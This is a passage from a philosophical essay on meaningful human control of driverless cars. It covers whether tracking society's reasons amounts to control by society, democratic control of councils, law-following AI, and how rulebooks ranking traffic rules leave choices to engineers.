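Veluwenkamp moves further from a pure risk standard with the idea of control misalignment. If the right distribution of control matters for its own sake, even an extremely safe fleet could be objectionable because the wrong people control it. But if distribution matters only because bad distributions cause accidents, the idea helps explain those accidents without adding a standard beyond acceptable risk.

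### What safety leaves out

In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory, a system that serves worthy goals efficiently is not necessarily under human control. A reef may protect a harbour from storms better than any wall, but the harbour master does not control it. Similarly, a car that saves lives for reasons nobody understands is not under human control.

A defender of the risk standard can ask why human control is needed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want control in order to avoid unreasonable risks, preserve human responsibility, and make sure that people have somewhere to turn when things go wrong. The risk standard serves the first purpose but does less for the other two. For example, if a well-tested autonomous car kills someone and no one is to blame, the car's acceptable risk level doesn't give the family anyone to talk to.

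Machines are not vulnerable to blame or anger, but *Find the Gap* treats it as a bigger problem that the people around them are often cut off from both too. Large organizations seldom make the people who could take responsibility accessible to those who were harmed. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* also starts from the victims and asks how they can make sense of what happened to them.

These are good reasons to want someone answerable, but that person need not control how the cars drive. A defender of the risk standard can add an answerable person as a second requirement.

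The desire for authority is harder to accommodate. Citizens may want to decide how machines behave on their streets, as well as to be safe from them. Suppose a foreign government took over a country's traffic laws and halved the number of deaths. Many citizens would welcome the result but still object that the laws were theirs to make. The lower death toll would not answer their objection, because it is not about risk.

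### A safe fleet that no public body can change

Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in a region, and a company offers to replace them with a fleet of self-driving cars that would kill 10. The company has sealed the driving software, so no legislature, regulator or court can change the rules it follows. For now, those rules happen to match what the public wants.

Under the risk standard, the fleet is probably permissible, and refusing it would lead to about 90 more deaths a year. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could ask whether ten deaths is low enough for a machine. They could also object that fixed rules become dangerous as streets change, for example when a city turns a main road into a play street. If the company updated its cars wisely on its own initiative, this objection would no longer apply, and the standard would give no reason to reject the arrangement.

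The verdict is different under the substitution claim. The fleet matches public values without tracking them, because it would drive the same way if those values changed. If the public decided it wanted slower traffic, the cars would keep driving at the old speed. If the sealed rules had required the cars to obey whatever limit the city posts, the city would have kept some control, at least over speed.

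People who want a human present would object to the empty cars, even if the public could amend the software. They might be satisfied if a company employee watched each car and could override it, although this would give the public no more power to change the rules. People who want someone to be answerable would look for a person at the company who understands the fleet and accepts responsibility for it. If they found one, they could say that the fleet was under meaningful human control, but that the company held that control.

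The case counts against treating acceptable risk as the whole standard, because the public has lost something even though its streets are safer. But the region should not necessarily refuse the fleet. The obvious course is to license it only on the condition that the public has the power to amend or suspend the rules. If the company agrees, this need not lead to any extra deaths. If the company won't agree, a legislature would struggle to defend accepting an extra 90 deaths a year to keep authority over traffic. Refusing the fleet would be easier to defend if the difference were two or three deaths. The legislature would also have to consider how hard it would be to reverse a decision to accept the fleet in 20 years, when few residents could still drive and the company had no competitors left.

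## Whether responding to society's reasons amounts to being controlled by society

Suppose a town council cuts the speed limit on a street from 50 to 30 km/h, and the driverless taxis that use the street slow down that night. Unlike the fleet with sealed software, these cars respond when the public's rules change. Those who defend the substitution claim would call this control by society. A critic can accept their account of how the cars behave but deny that society controls them, because a thing can vary with somebody's reasons without being under that person's control. A shopkeeper might put umbrellas in the window whenever she sees her neighbour leave home with one, but the neighbour doesn't control the shop.

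### Two kinds of reason

Philosophers use "reason" in two senses. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something, whether or not anyone notices it. A motivating reason is what moves a person to act, which on Donald Davidson's influential account is a belief paired with a desire. Veluwenkamp (2022) gives the example of Alida, who takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one. Raz likewise accepts in *Reasons* that people can act intentionally for a supposed reason that is false, or that is no reason at all.

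Councils can make the same mistake. Suppose the councillors voted for a 30 km/h limit because they believed a school was about to open on the street, but the school opened somewhere else. They had a motivating reason for the new limit, but it rested on a false belief.

Veluwenkamp complains that writers on meaningful human control blur this distinction. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale of reasons, for example, lists intentions, plans, goals, norms and values, and he thinks none of these is strictly a reason. Designers need to know whether a system should track people's intentions or the reasons they have, because the two can conflict. The distinction between near and distant reasons does not answer this question, since a driver can be wrong about whether turning right leads to the exit and also about whether getting home early will help her career.

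He argues that a system must track normative reasons. The theory of tracking gets much of its appeal from accounts of moral responsibility such as Fischer and Ravizza's, and those accounts make sense only if "reasons" means normative reasons. A drug addict responds very well to her motivating reasons, which are a craving and the belief that the drug will satisfy it. She lacks control because she cannot respond to the facts that count in favour of stopping, such as the better life she would have.

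This is convincing about the addict, but her case is about self-control. For one party to control another, responding to bad reasons seems to be enough. A chauffeur who follows his employer's mistaken directions is still under the employer's control. Under the theory itself, a commander who uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack controls the weapon, and it is hard to see how that could be true if the weapon had to respond to what the commander *ought* to do.

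Some philosophers, following Bernard Williams, think that a person's normative reasons depend on what motivates them. Veluwenkamp replies that a villain surely has a reason to reform even if he doesn't want to. Others suggest that reasons depend on what people would want under ideal conditions. On this view, a car that tracked the public's reasons would have to follow what citizens would want if they were better informed or more rational, which could be quite different from what they voted for.

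### Veluwenkamp's argument

Veluwenkamp then asks whether tracking normative reasons can show who controls a system. His argument has three premises:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible if a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important role in attributing that responsibility.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play this role.

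He concludes that the theory, as its supporters first defended it, is incompatible with any moral view on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

A reason is agent-relative if it makes essential reference to the person who has it, and agent-neutral if it applies to everyone in the same circumstances without such a reference. If I should visit a woman because she is *my* mother, my reason is agent-relative. If I should visit her because it would produce a certain amount of happiness, my reason is agent-neutral, and visiting a stranger who would enjoy it equally would be just as good. Classical utilitarians hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral.

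Veluwenkamp supports the first premise by pointing to why people wanted meaningful human control. They worried that nobody would be responsible for what a machine did, or that nobody could find out who was. Suppose a drone counted as under control if and only if it always chose the option with the fewest casualties. If it then killed someone unjustly, knowing that it was "under control" would not help anyone find the person responsible.

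He quotes the theory's supporters for the second premise. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write that identifying the people whose reasons a system tracks helps determine who controls it, and to what extent. In a 2018 paper on lorries that drive in convoy, Calvert and colleagues made a driver's responsibility depend on how far the vehicle responds to the driver's intentions. Veluwenkamp finds the idea attractive because it connects a person to an action even without a direct causal link.

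The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Suppose a child is about to step in front of a robotaxi. That is a reason for the car to brake. If reasons are agent-neutral, the engineer, the passenger, the council and a passer-by all share that reason, so a car that brakes has responded to all of them. Its behaviour therefore does not show that either society or the engineer is in control.

The conclusion is conditional, and many people believe that at least some reasons are agent-relative. But this helps the substitution claim less than one might expect. Suppose the engineer has a special reason not to injure anyone herself, and her manager has a special reason not to injure anyone himself. These are different reasons, but the same careful driving satisfies both. Tracking can show whose reasons a car follows only when people's reasons call for different behaviour, as when the law requires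 30 km/h and a passenger wants to go faster.

### Three ways forward

Veluwenkamp offers supporters of the theory three replies, and each changes the substitution claim in a different way.

They could deny that reasons are agent-neutral. He considers this a drawback because it rules out many moral theories, including most versions of consequentialism. The substitution claim would also need reasons that belong specifically to society. Baum and colleagues tie reasons to the role of the person delegating a task, which suggests where such reasons might come from. In their example, a norm of confidentiality may rest on reasons that anyone has, but a researcher includes it in her instructions to her AI secretary because she belongs to a particular institution. Similarly, everyone has a reason to want fewer injuries on a street, but the town council has a duty to protect the people who use it. This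 account fits a council better than society as a whole, because society holds no office.

Supporters of the theory could instead say that a system must track motivating reasons. These are mental states, so they always belong to somebody, and Veluwenkamp's third premise is no longer a problem. This fits the everyday idea that society controls the cars if they do what society wants. On this view, the cars should slow down even though the council was wrong about the school. But supporters could then no longer use accounts of individual responsibility to support the theory, so they would need to justify it another way. They would also have to explain how a council, let alone a society, can have beliefs and desires.

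Veluwenkamp prefers to give up the second premise. Tracking would then require only that a system respond to the relevant normative reasons and facts. Tracing alone would determine who is responsible, and the people to whom the system's actions trace back would be in control. Only part of the substitution claim would then hold. A robotaxi with no operator could still be under meaningful human control, and that would still require, in part, responding to good public reasons. But an engineer or manager would be in control rather than society, which would supply some of the standards for the car's behaviour.

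### Whose reasons a law expresses

Society can be the controller only if its laws express reasons that are in some sense its own. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write that government "expresses its reasons through laws and regulations". This could mean that a law gives drivers reasons, or that it reveals its makers' reasons.

Raz (1999) argues in *Practical Reason and Norms* that a rule gives those it applies to a reason to do what it requires and also an "exclusionary" reason, which is a reason not to act on some of the reasons against doing it. A driver who is late and sees an empty road has reasons to drive at 50 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. The limit outweighs these reasons, and it is also a reason to leave some of them out of the decision. A robotaxi whose software weighed the limit against demand during the company's busiest hours would not be treating it as a rule in this sense, even if it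 usually drove at 30.

Raz also thinks that laws must have something like an author. Leiter Reports' *On Raz's Claim that an Authoritative Directive Must be Someone's View* (2010) sets out his argument, which starts from the idea that all law claims authority. A directive can claim authority only if it expresses someone's view of what ought to be done, and only if people can understand it without consulting the reasons behind it. The speed limit meets both requirements, because it expresses the council's view and a driver or a car can read the number on a sign without studying crash statistics.

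Raz used the first requirement against Ronald Dworkin, who held that some principles are legally binding because of their moral content. On Dworkin's view, a law might not express anyone's judgement about what people should do. The blog post argues that the same objection applies to H. L. A. Hart, who thought officials in some legal systems use moral criteria to decide what counts as law. A law student had pointed out that these officials do express the view that they ought to use those criteria. The post agrees but replies that a particular norm can pass the officials' moral test without expressing anyone's view about what that norm requires.

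Public values raise the same difficulty for driverless cars. A legislature can require cars to drive considerately without having any view about whether they should wait behind a delivery van or pass it. If a car works out which is more considerate and does it, its behaviour might be excellent, but it has not followed anyone's decision about the van. So it is much easier to say whose reasons a car tracks when it obeys a speed limit than when it responds to courtesy.

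### A council with a mind of its own

Even a clear rule can come from people with different motives. One councillor may have wanted a speed limit to reduce injuries, another to reduce noise and a third to reduce through traffic. It is not obvious that the council itself had any reason for the limit.

List (2021) holds that organized collectives such as corporations, courts and states can be agents with intentions and goals beyond those of their members. Pettit's *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* (2019) also treats the state as an agent, not merely as an apparatus through which individuals act. If this is right, a council can have reasons even when its members disagree about their own.

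But a group needs some organization to have consistent aims. Pettit points out that majority votes can contradict each other even when every voter is consistent. His abstract example can be adapted to three councillors who vote on whether to lower the limit on Mill Street, on School Street, and on both:

| Councillor | Lower it on Mill Street? | Lower it on School Street? | Lower it on both? |
|---|---|---|---|
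| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

No car could follow all three majority decisions. The council can solve this with a procedure, such as letting the votes on the individual streets decide. The public has no such procedure apart from its institutions. So for society to control a car through its laws, the public has to control a body such as the council, and that body's decisions have to control the car.

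### How the public might control the council

Pettit (2013) develops a detailed account of the first of these relationships in *Democratic control*. It requires people to have an influence on government that is "individualized, unconditioned and efficacious", and that pushes government in a direction they find acceptable. Roughly, each person must have a share in the influence, it must not depend on anyone else's goodwill, and it must be strong enough to work.

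Direction matters because influence alone is not control. *Theorems and Models in Political Theory* (Ingham, 2015) recounts Pettit's example of a person waving their hands in the middle of an intersection. This person influences the traffic, but only by causing chaos. A police officer who makes similar gestures imposes a pattern on the traffic and therefore controls it. The example also shows that someone can control an outcome through other people's actions, since each driver still steers their own car.

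Pettit proposes that citizens share equally in setting limits on what the state may do. He compares this to giving a friend your passport because you spend too much on impulsive weekends abroad, and telling them to return it only at a week's notice. When the friend refuses to hand it over on a Friday, they interfere with your plans without dominating you, because you set the terms. Pettit prefers shared limits to two more demanding ideas. One is that each citizen consents to how the state rules, which is not feasible where people disagree. The other is that citizens form a collective will and command the state to carry it out, which leaves the minority under a will they do not share.

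He admits that the comparison is imperfect. Nobody chose to set up the state, it has power over millions of people at once, and citizens never all agreed on its terms. He therefore asks for a system of influence that everyone can access equally, and whose constraints anyone willing to live with others as equals is ready to accept. By his test, the system works if people can regard unwelcome decisions as "tough luck" and not as the imposition of someone else's will. Residents whose street fills with robotaxis might accept this after a fair public decision, but not if the company had chosen their street on its own.

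Ingham thinks Pettit's account of how democracy would achieve this falls short. In Pettit's model, public debate produces norms that everyone accepts, and these norms limit what the government may choose. But a decision can respect every shared norm and still be unacceptable to everybody, because each person may reject it because of a norm that others don't share. Similarly, a student can accept a university's grading rules without accepting the grade a professor gives under them.

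Government can even respond to people's views in the wrong direction. Ingham's example concerns principles of justice, but it works equally well with speed limits. Suppose a government can choose 30, 40 or 50 km/h and prefers the highest speed it can get. It has to respect every norm that both of its two citizens accept:

- At first, both citizens accept a norm that rules out 50. The second also accepts a norm that permits only 30. The government therefore chooses 40, which the second citizen finds unacceptable.
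- The second citizen then gives up both of those norms and adopts one that permits only 40. No shared norm now rules out 50, so the government switches to 50.

The second citizen came to support the existing limit, and the government changed it as a result. Both citizens reject 50, but for different reasons, so neither reason constrains the government. Ingham proves more generally that, under popular control as Pettit models it, either the government sometimes responds perversely in this way or a single citizen's views determine policy. Policy in this example varies with what citizens think, but few people would say that the citizens control it.

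### Three cars and a new speed limit

The remaining relationship is between the council and the cars. Suppose three driverless cars use the street after the council cuts the speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h. Car A reads the new limit that night. Car B keeps the old limit until a software update three weeks later. Car C was already driving at 30 because its maker had capped its speed to save battery.

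Nozick's two conditionals, adapted to this rule, are that the car would not keep to 30 if the limit were different, and that it would keep to 30 in a wide range of circumstances if 30 were the limit. The table gives each car's speed on a clear road the next morning.

| Car | Limit cut to 30, as happened | Limit left at 50 | Limit cut to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 |
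| C | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Car A meets both conditionals, provided it would also read the limit in rain or heavy traffic. Car C meets the second but fails the first. Driving at 30 where 50 is allowed breaks no law, so the failure would become apparent only if the council chose a limit below 30. Car B fails the second conditional for three weeks and meets it afterwards.

On the first morning, a traffic officer with a speed gun would rank A and C equally and B last. But B does better than C on whether the council's decisions make a difference, because the new limit eventually reaches B.

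Whether B tracks the council depends on how much delay is acceptable. For Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, a time lag does not change how reasons rank. But it can determine whether a car responds at all, because B can follow only decisions that last longer than its update cycle. If the council lowered the speed limit for a two-week children's festival, B might get the update after the festival had ended.

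### What more the council would need

Car A's speed rises and falls with the limit, but this may not be enough for the council to control the car. Suppose a taxi company in a distant country programs its cars to follow whatever limit this council posts. Those cars slow down on the same night as car A and just as reliably. The council has never heard of them, and it would be odd to say that it controls them.

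To control Car A's speed, the council needs, among other things, the power to change the limit. If national law fixed the limit and the council could not alter it, Car A would still respond to a change in the limit, so the conditionals would be true, but the council could do nothing to change the car's speed. Fischer and Ravizza's theory likewise concerns how a mechanism would respond in other circumstances, not whether anyone could bring those circumstances about.

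The council also needs to know whether the cars follow the rule. If it assumed that car B had slowed down, it might let children play near the road three weeks too early. It could easily mistake car C's battery-saving cap for obedience. To find out whether a car follows the rule, the council would need to see the car's software or test the car with a different limit.

Finally, the council needs a way to enforce the limit. Car A reads the limit because its maker designed it to. If the maker could switch this off at busy times and the council could only complain, the council's influence would depend on the maker's goodwill, so it would not be "unconditioned" in Pettit's sense. Similarly, the passport arrangement would give you little control if your friend could rewrite the terms whenever they liked. Fines or the power to suspend the fleet would make the council's influence more secure.

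A council that can set, check and enforce a speed limit has a good claim to control how fast robotaxis drive on the street, though not necessarily how they pass a van. A sceptic could object that even with these powers, the council only regulates the developer, and the developer controls the car. We don't usually say that a council controls a human driver who slows down at a sign. But two parties can control different things about the same vehicle, as when a police officer at an intersection controls the flow of traffic while drivers control their own cars.

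### Whether covariation is enough after all

People who think that covariation is enough for control have a good reply, which is that the power to change, check and enforce a rule is part of what makes covariation reliable, not an extra requirement. A car has to respond to the speed limit in a wide range of circumstances, including when its maker would profit by ignoring the limit. If car A would speed up in that case, it never fully tracked the limit.

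They can say something similar about the power to change the rule. The car is supposed to track the council's reasons, not the number on a sign. If the council changed its mind but could not change the limit, a car that followed the sign would no longer be tracking the council's reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio count legal and political institutions as parts of the system that has to respond, so that system can include a council's procedures and a police force's inspections. The council has no view about how fast the distant taxi fleet should go, and if it formed one, those cars would not respond.

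This reply removes much of the disagreement, but it also means that engineers cannot achieve tracking with software alone. To show that a robotaxi tracks society's reasons, its defenders would need evidence about how the public influences councils and legislatures, as well as evidence about the car.

A further case is harder for them. Suppose car D's maker ignores speed limits but studies the same crash statistics as the council. Because of those statistics, the council cuts the limit and the maker slows its cars on the same night. If the street had been safer, the limit and the car's speed would both have stayed at 50. On Veluwenkamp's reading, where reasons are facts, car D tracks the council's normative reasons very well. But the council has no influence over the car. If the council and the maker ever read the statistics differently, the car would follow the maker's reading.

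The council is therefore in control only if the car responds to the council's decision, and not just to the facts that justify it. Raz's account of rules explains how this can still count as responding to a normative reason. Once the council has set the limit, the fact that it did so is a reason to drive at 30, even if the school never opened. This reason applies to everyone who uses the street, so it belongs to no one in particular, but the council created it. A car's response to it therefore reveals whose decision the car is following, which Veluwenkamp's argument seemed to rule out for reasons that everyone shares.

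It does not show who is responsible if the car hits someone at 30 km/h because of faulty brakes. The council chose the speed but may know nothing about the brakes, so Veluwenkamp is right that tracing has to settle that question. If no public body has turned a value into a decision, the value has no author in the way the speed limit does. A robotaxi might respond to courtesy better than most human drivers do, but that would not mean anyone in society was controlling it.

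## Whether laws and public values say enough to settle each decision

An operator applies the rules of the road and also decides whatever they leave open. For example, the law may let a driver either pass a stopped van or wait behind it. The driver chooses and is rarely asked why. A car with no operator still has to do one or the other. So even if a council controls how fast a robotaxi drives, society's laws and values may not be enough to determine what else the car does.

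### Choices that reasons do not settle

Kozlovski (2025) argues in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that laws and public values often do not settle a decision, and that the theory of meaningful human control has overlooked this. The argument starts from a common view of rational choice, which holds that people should compare the strength of the reasons for each option. They should take the option that is better all things considered, or may as well toss a coin if two are exactly equal. Reasons underdetermine a choice when neither option is better but the two are not equal either.

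Raz's example is a person choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal. Philosophers often test for this by improving one option slightly. If the careers were equal, an extra £100 a year for the lawyer would settle the choice, but for most people torn between the two it wouldn't. Raz thinks most choices are like this, with several reasonable options and none that is required.

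One explanation is that the options have no common unit of measurement. They can still be compared. There is no unit of justice, as Kozlovski points out, but an immigration policy that rejects people because of their names is plainly less just than one with fair quotas. Reasons can therefore rule out the bad options and still leave several acceptable ones. For the robotaxi behind the van, they rule out hitting the van but may not settle whether delaying everyone behind by a minute is worse than crossing a solid line into an empty lane.

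Kozlovski examines three proposals for deciding what a system should track and thinks none of them solves the problem. One, from Veluwenkamp, is that systems should track only normative reasons. But the facts in favour of law and of the clarinet are normative reasons, and they don't settle the choice between the two. Kozlovski adds that a car that responded only to good reasons might refuse to drive a gambling addict to a casino, and that refusing seems wrong even though the trip is a terrible idea.

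Another proposal is to let a system act only in situations where people have judged it acceptable for it to do so. This could stop the car from considering why its passenger wants to go to the casino. But even in those situations, the remaining reasons may not single out one option.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale of proximal and distal reasons comes closest to settling each decision. If every reason had a number on the scale, a system could always calculate which one outweighs the others. Kozlovski objects that this would require a unit that may not exist, and gives the example of an officer whose soldiers mutiny over unpaid wages. Commanders have dealt with mutinies by negotiating and by executing people, and it would be absurd to think a computer could work out the ideal response by adding up weights.

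This objection is stronger against weights than against rankings. A ranking can put safety above punctuality without setting how many minutes of delay equal one injury, and the two-rule algorithm that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose needs only a ranking. Engineers have built driving software on rankings, but rankings have problems of their own.

### With nobody there to choose

Kozlovski describes two ways for people to choose when reasons don't settle a decision. One is to make a vague standard precise by picking one of its legitimate meanings. A driver who wants to be considerate might take that to mean causing the least total delay, or never making an oncoming driver slow down. The other, from the philosopher Ruth Chang, is to commit to an option, which she thinks can create a new reason for it. Someone who commits to the clarinet, for example, gains a musician's reasons to practise.

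Engineers can do the first in advance by defining "considerate" in the software. The second is harder to transfer to an empty car, because Chang is describing how people shape their own lives, and no one does that through a robotaxi's decision to wait. A company could commit itself to a patient or an assertive style of driving, but that commitment would not be society's.

When laws and public values leave a choice open, it is also harder to answer for what the car did. Kozlovski imagines an AI meal planner that recommends a banana because it is creamy. That is a reason to choose the banana, but it doesn't explain why the planner passed over a sweet pear. A robotaxi company could likewise explain that its car crossed the line because the oncoming lane was clear and a queue was forming, but there were also good reasons to wait. A human driver can say "I decided to go" and take responsibility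 for the decision. The company's manager can do something similar only if they know which trade-offs the engineers built in.

Defenders of the substitution claim can fairly reply that if waiting and crossing are both acceptable, a car that does either has responded to society's reasons as well as anyone could. This reply preserves the tracking condition, but it means society controls only the range of options and somebody else chooses within it.

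The choice between waiting behind a stopped van and passing it matters more for a large fleet, because identical software does the same thing every time, while one driver may wait today and pass tomorrow. If a fleet waits for a minute behind each of 1,000 vans a day, its cars spend almost 17 hours a day standing in traffic lanes. That might give a council a good reason to prefer one policy, even if there was no decisive reason to wait or pass in the case of a single van. The public could then decide some questions that an individual driver has no decisive reason to settle either way, provided somebody knows about those questions and asks the public.

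### Laws that are vague, conflict or need breaking

Some gaps come more from how legislators write than from the nature of reasons. Britain makes it an offence to drive without "reasonable consideration" for other road users. This standard does not specify how long a car may block a lane, but it works because drivers, police officers and magistrates share a rough idea of what it means.

Other rules are clear but conflict with each other or with custom. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) describes a motorway where the limit is 65 miles per hour but most people drive at 80. An automated car can obey the limit or keep up with traffic, and either choice may increase the risk of an accident.

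Sensible drivers also sometimes break rules, such as the ban on crossing a solid line. Legislators can write exceptions for some of these cases. Britain's Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear, so the robotaxi could lawfully pass the van there. But the exception permits the robotaxi to pass without requiring it to, so the law still doesn't settle whether it should.

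### AI that follows the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) discuss AI agents that do skilled computer work. They argue that designers should build these agents to refuse illegal actions, especially when the agents work for governments. Earlier proposals involved translating a few laws into computer code, but O'Keefe and colleagues expect agents to read the law in ordinary language, look up changes and consult lawyers in hard cases.

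A follow-up report, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues' *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), summarizes why law might constrain machines better than moral values do. Democratic institutions make the law, its sources are few and authoritative, and it is usually more precise than morality. Courts can also settle disputes about what it means. These reasons support the substitution claim more strongly for law than for public values.

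However, the proposal doesn't replace the operator with the law. A law-following agent is loyal to its principal, and the law only limits what the principal can have it do. The principal decides whatever the law leaves open. A robotaxi that followed the law perfectly would therefore still serve its company's purposes within legal limits.

O'Keefe and colleagues consider two ways for an agent to deal with unclear law. It could rely on its own judgement, but it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions, and acting on them could threaten the stability of the legal order. Or it could predict what a court would decide, which ties its behaviour to people with the authority to interpret the law. But some legal questions are unlikely ever to reach a court. The agent would also have to ignore factors such as its chances of bribing a judge or hiding evidence when making its predictions, since these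 affect who wins a case but not what is legal.

For traffic law, the second approach would work well where courts have decided many cases. But few people go to court for crossing a line to get round a van, so there may be little to base a prediction on. Robotaxi companies might also be tempted to predict fines instead of judgments. Their cars might then cross the line on streets where the police never stop anyone, whether or not the law allows it.

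They also doubt that an agent should avoid every action it predicts may be unlawful. Legislators do not expect perfect compliance with every law, and some disobedience probably helps legal systems to develop. The workshop's participants noted that people often resent perfect enforcement even of traffic laws they approve of. They also asked whether a law-following AI should read statutes by their wording or by their purpose. In the van's case, the two readings could lead to different decisions. The wording forbids crossing the line, but the purpose is presumably to prevent head-on collisions, which are very unlikely when the lane is empty.

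Vague standards may be less of an obstacle than they seem. The workshop discussed research comparing how people and language models judge whether someone acted reasonably. When deciding whether failing to take a precaution was negligent, both human jurors and language models give more weight to how common the precaution is than to its cost and effectiveness. A car with such a model might therefore apply "reasonable consideration" much as a jury would, but it might also cross the line because other drivers do. Some participants wanted a stricter test, under which an AI acts unreasonably if it causes injuries more often than humans and machines doing the same activity do as a group. That test would be useful for judging a fleet's crash record but would give almost no guidance on what a car should do when its lane is blocked.

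### Ranking the rules

Engineers cannot leave these questions open, because the planner must output a path. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) described how they handled the problem at nuTonomy, which was then developing driverless taxis. They wrote each rule as a function that scores every possible outcome by how badly it breaks the rule, with zero for full compliance. A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority.

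The scores matter because the engineers assumed that cars will sometimes have to break rules. If every speeding violation scored one, a car that had to exceed the limit briefly could not lower its score by slowing down again. So the score can be the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed. For collisions with people, the score can be the energy transferred to their bodies, so that a car unable to avoid hitting someone still brakes as hard as it can.

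To compare two outcomes x and y, the planner finds every rule r that x breaks more than y does (r(x) > r(y)). Outcome x is at least as good as y if, for each of these rules, x breaks some higher-ranked rule less than y does. When all the rules are ranked in a single order, this means comparing the outcomes on the top rule first and moving down only to break ties.

Suppose the robotaxi behind the van can wait a minute for the van to leave, cross the solid line, or squeeze past within its own lane. None of these options leads to a collision, so a top-ranked rule against collisions does not help choose between them. The table gives invented scores on three further rules.

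| Path | Clearance: centimetres too close to the van | Line: centimetres over the solid line | Delay: seconds lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 80 | 5 |
| Squeeze past | 60 | 0 | 5 |

If clearance comes first, squeezing past drops out. If the line comes next, crossing drops out too and the car waits. Swap the line and delay, and the car crosses. There are six possible orders:

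| Ranking, most important first | Path chosen |
|---|---|
| Clearance, line, delay | Wait |
| Line, clearance, delay | Wait |
| Clearance, delay, line | Cross the line |
| Delay, clearance, line | Cross the line |
| Line, delay, clearance | Squeeze past |
| Delay, line, clearance | Squeeze past |

With the same street, van and three rules, each path is chosen under two of the six rankings, and the car always breaks the lowest-ranked rule. Censi and colleagues got a similar result when their planner worked out a path round a stationary vehicle. The path crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room when clearance ranked above lane-keeping, but stayed in the lane and passed too close when the order was reversed.

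A rulebook need not rank every pair of rules. Suppose a city gives avoiding delay top priority because vans keep holding up its buses, but takes no view on whether keeping clearance matters more than not crossing the line. Crossing the line and squeezing past are then both better than waiting, but neither is better than the other. This is Kozlovski's problem in mathematical form. Censi and colleagues regard partial ranking as an advantage, because it leaves engineers free to decide what the rulebook's writers don't care about. But the planner they describe needs a complete order, so developers have to add priorities until none of these gaps remains.

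### What a ranking leaves to the engineers

Strict rankings can be too rigid. Under the first order in the table, the robotaxi would wait behind the van all afternoon rather than put a tyre one centimetre over the line. Censi and colleagues let engineers relax the ranking by placing two rules on the same level and adding their scores. If clearance still comes first, and each centimetre over the line and each second of delay adds one penalty point, waiting scores 60 and crossing scores 85, so the car waits. If each second adds two points instead, waiting scores 120 and crossing scores 90, so the car crosses. Adding the scores requires the common unit that Kozlovski doubted, and an engineer has to choose how many points each centimetre and second is worth.

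*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) points out that the two older methods, weighted sums and strict orders, are special cases of a rulebook. Engineers can combine them, using a strict order where one rule should always take priority and weights elsewhere. This gives engineers more ways to express what the public wants, but they must also make more decisions on the public's behalf.

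Wongpiromsarn, who also worked on the original rulebooks, adds tolerances. The planner estimates the risk of breaking each rule and counts only the part above an acceptable amount. If the tolerance for the solid line were a metre, the robotaxi's 80 centimetres would no longer count and the car would cross.

Her main example shows how much can depend on such settings even when everyone agrees on the ranking. A car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on a pavement, and its top rule is to avoid hitting them. If the car keeps its speed, there is a 0.1% chance that somebody steps out and is hit. Slowing down gently raises this to 1%, because some pedestrians think the car is letting them cross, but any impact would be less severe. Someone who wants the lowest average harm would keep the same speed, while someone who wants the least severe worst case would slow down gently.

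The car could also brake to a stop or move over by a metre. Either would avoid a collision altogether but break a lower-priority rule. If its designers accept a 0.1% chance of hitting someone, the car keeps its speed, because doing so counts as fully safe and breaks none of the other rules. Almost everyone would support putting pedestrians first, but whether the car brakes depends on that percentage, which few people outside the company are likely to see.

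### Who chose the order

Censi and colleagues thought that engineers should not make the most important of these choices. They wanted national and even global regulations, written after an informed public debate, to fix some of the rules and priorities, especially those on safety and liability. Manufacturers could then settle the rest as implementation details. An engineer might put the substitution claim into practice this way.

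One of their experiments shows why the public might want a say. They simulated two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead of the car, one in each lane, too late for it to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more distance to brake and so a slower impact. When the engineers ranked collisions that would be the car's own fault as worse than those caused by someone else, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, at a higher speed. This ranking has some merit, since people shouldn't have to fear that a car will swerve into them to soften somebody else's crash. It would also suit a company that wants to avoid paying damages, and nobody could tell from the car's behaviour which reason was behind the ranking.

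Writing a public rulebook would also take a lot of work. In 2019 nuTonomy's self-driving software used about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. They would arrange these in about a dozen priority groups, with human safety first and the order of the other groups open for discussion.

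One ranking of rules may not suit every situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of tests for automated driving, allows an ambulance on duty to put progress above the rules of the road and drive against traffic. At busy junctions, it prioritises behaviour that others can easily interpret, because hesitation confuses people. Somebody therefore has to decide what each ranking contains and when it applies.

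Some settings would be learned rather than chosen by a person. Censi and colleagues suggest that a car could use data on local driving to learn how much clearance to leave, so that it fits in with the local culture while the safety rules keep top priority. But if drivers in a city habitually pass too close to parked vans, the car would learn to do so too, without anyone deciding that this was acceptable.

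### What the public says it wants

If society is to set the order, somebody has to find out what society thinks. The largest attempt so far is the Moral Machine, an online survey which Rahwan helped build. By the time Edmond Awad, Rahwan and their colleagues published the results in 2018, it had collected almost 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. In each question, respondents chose who should die when a car's brakes failed, for example two elderly passengers or a child crossing against the lights.

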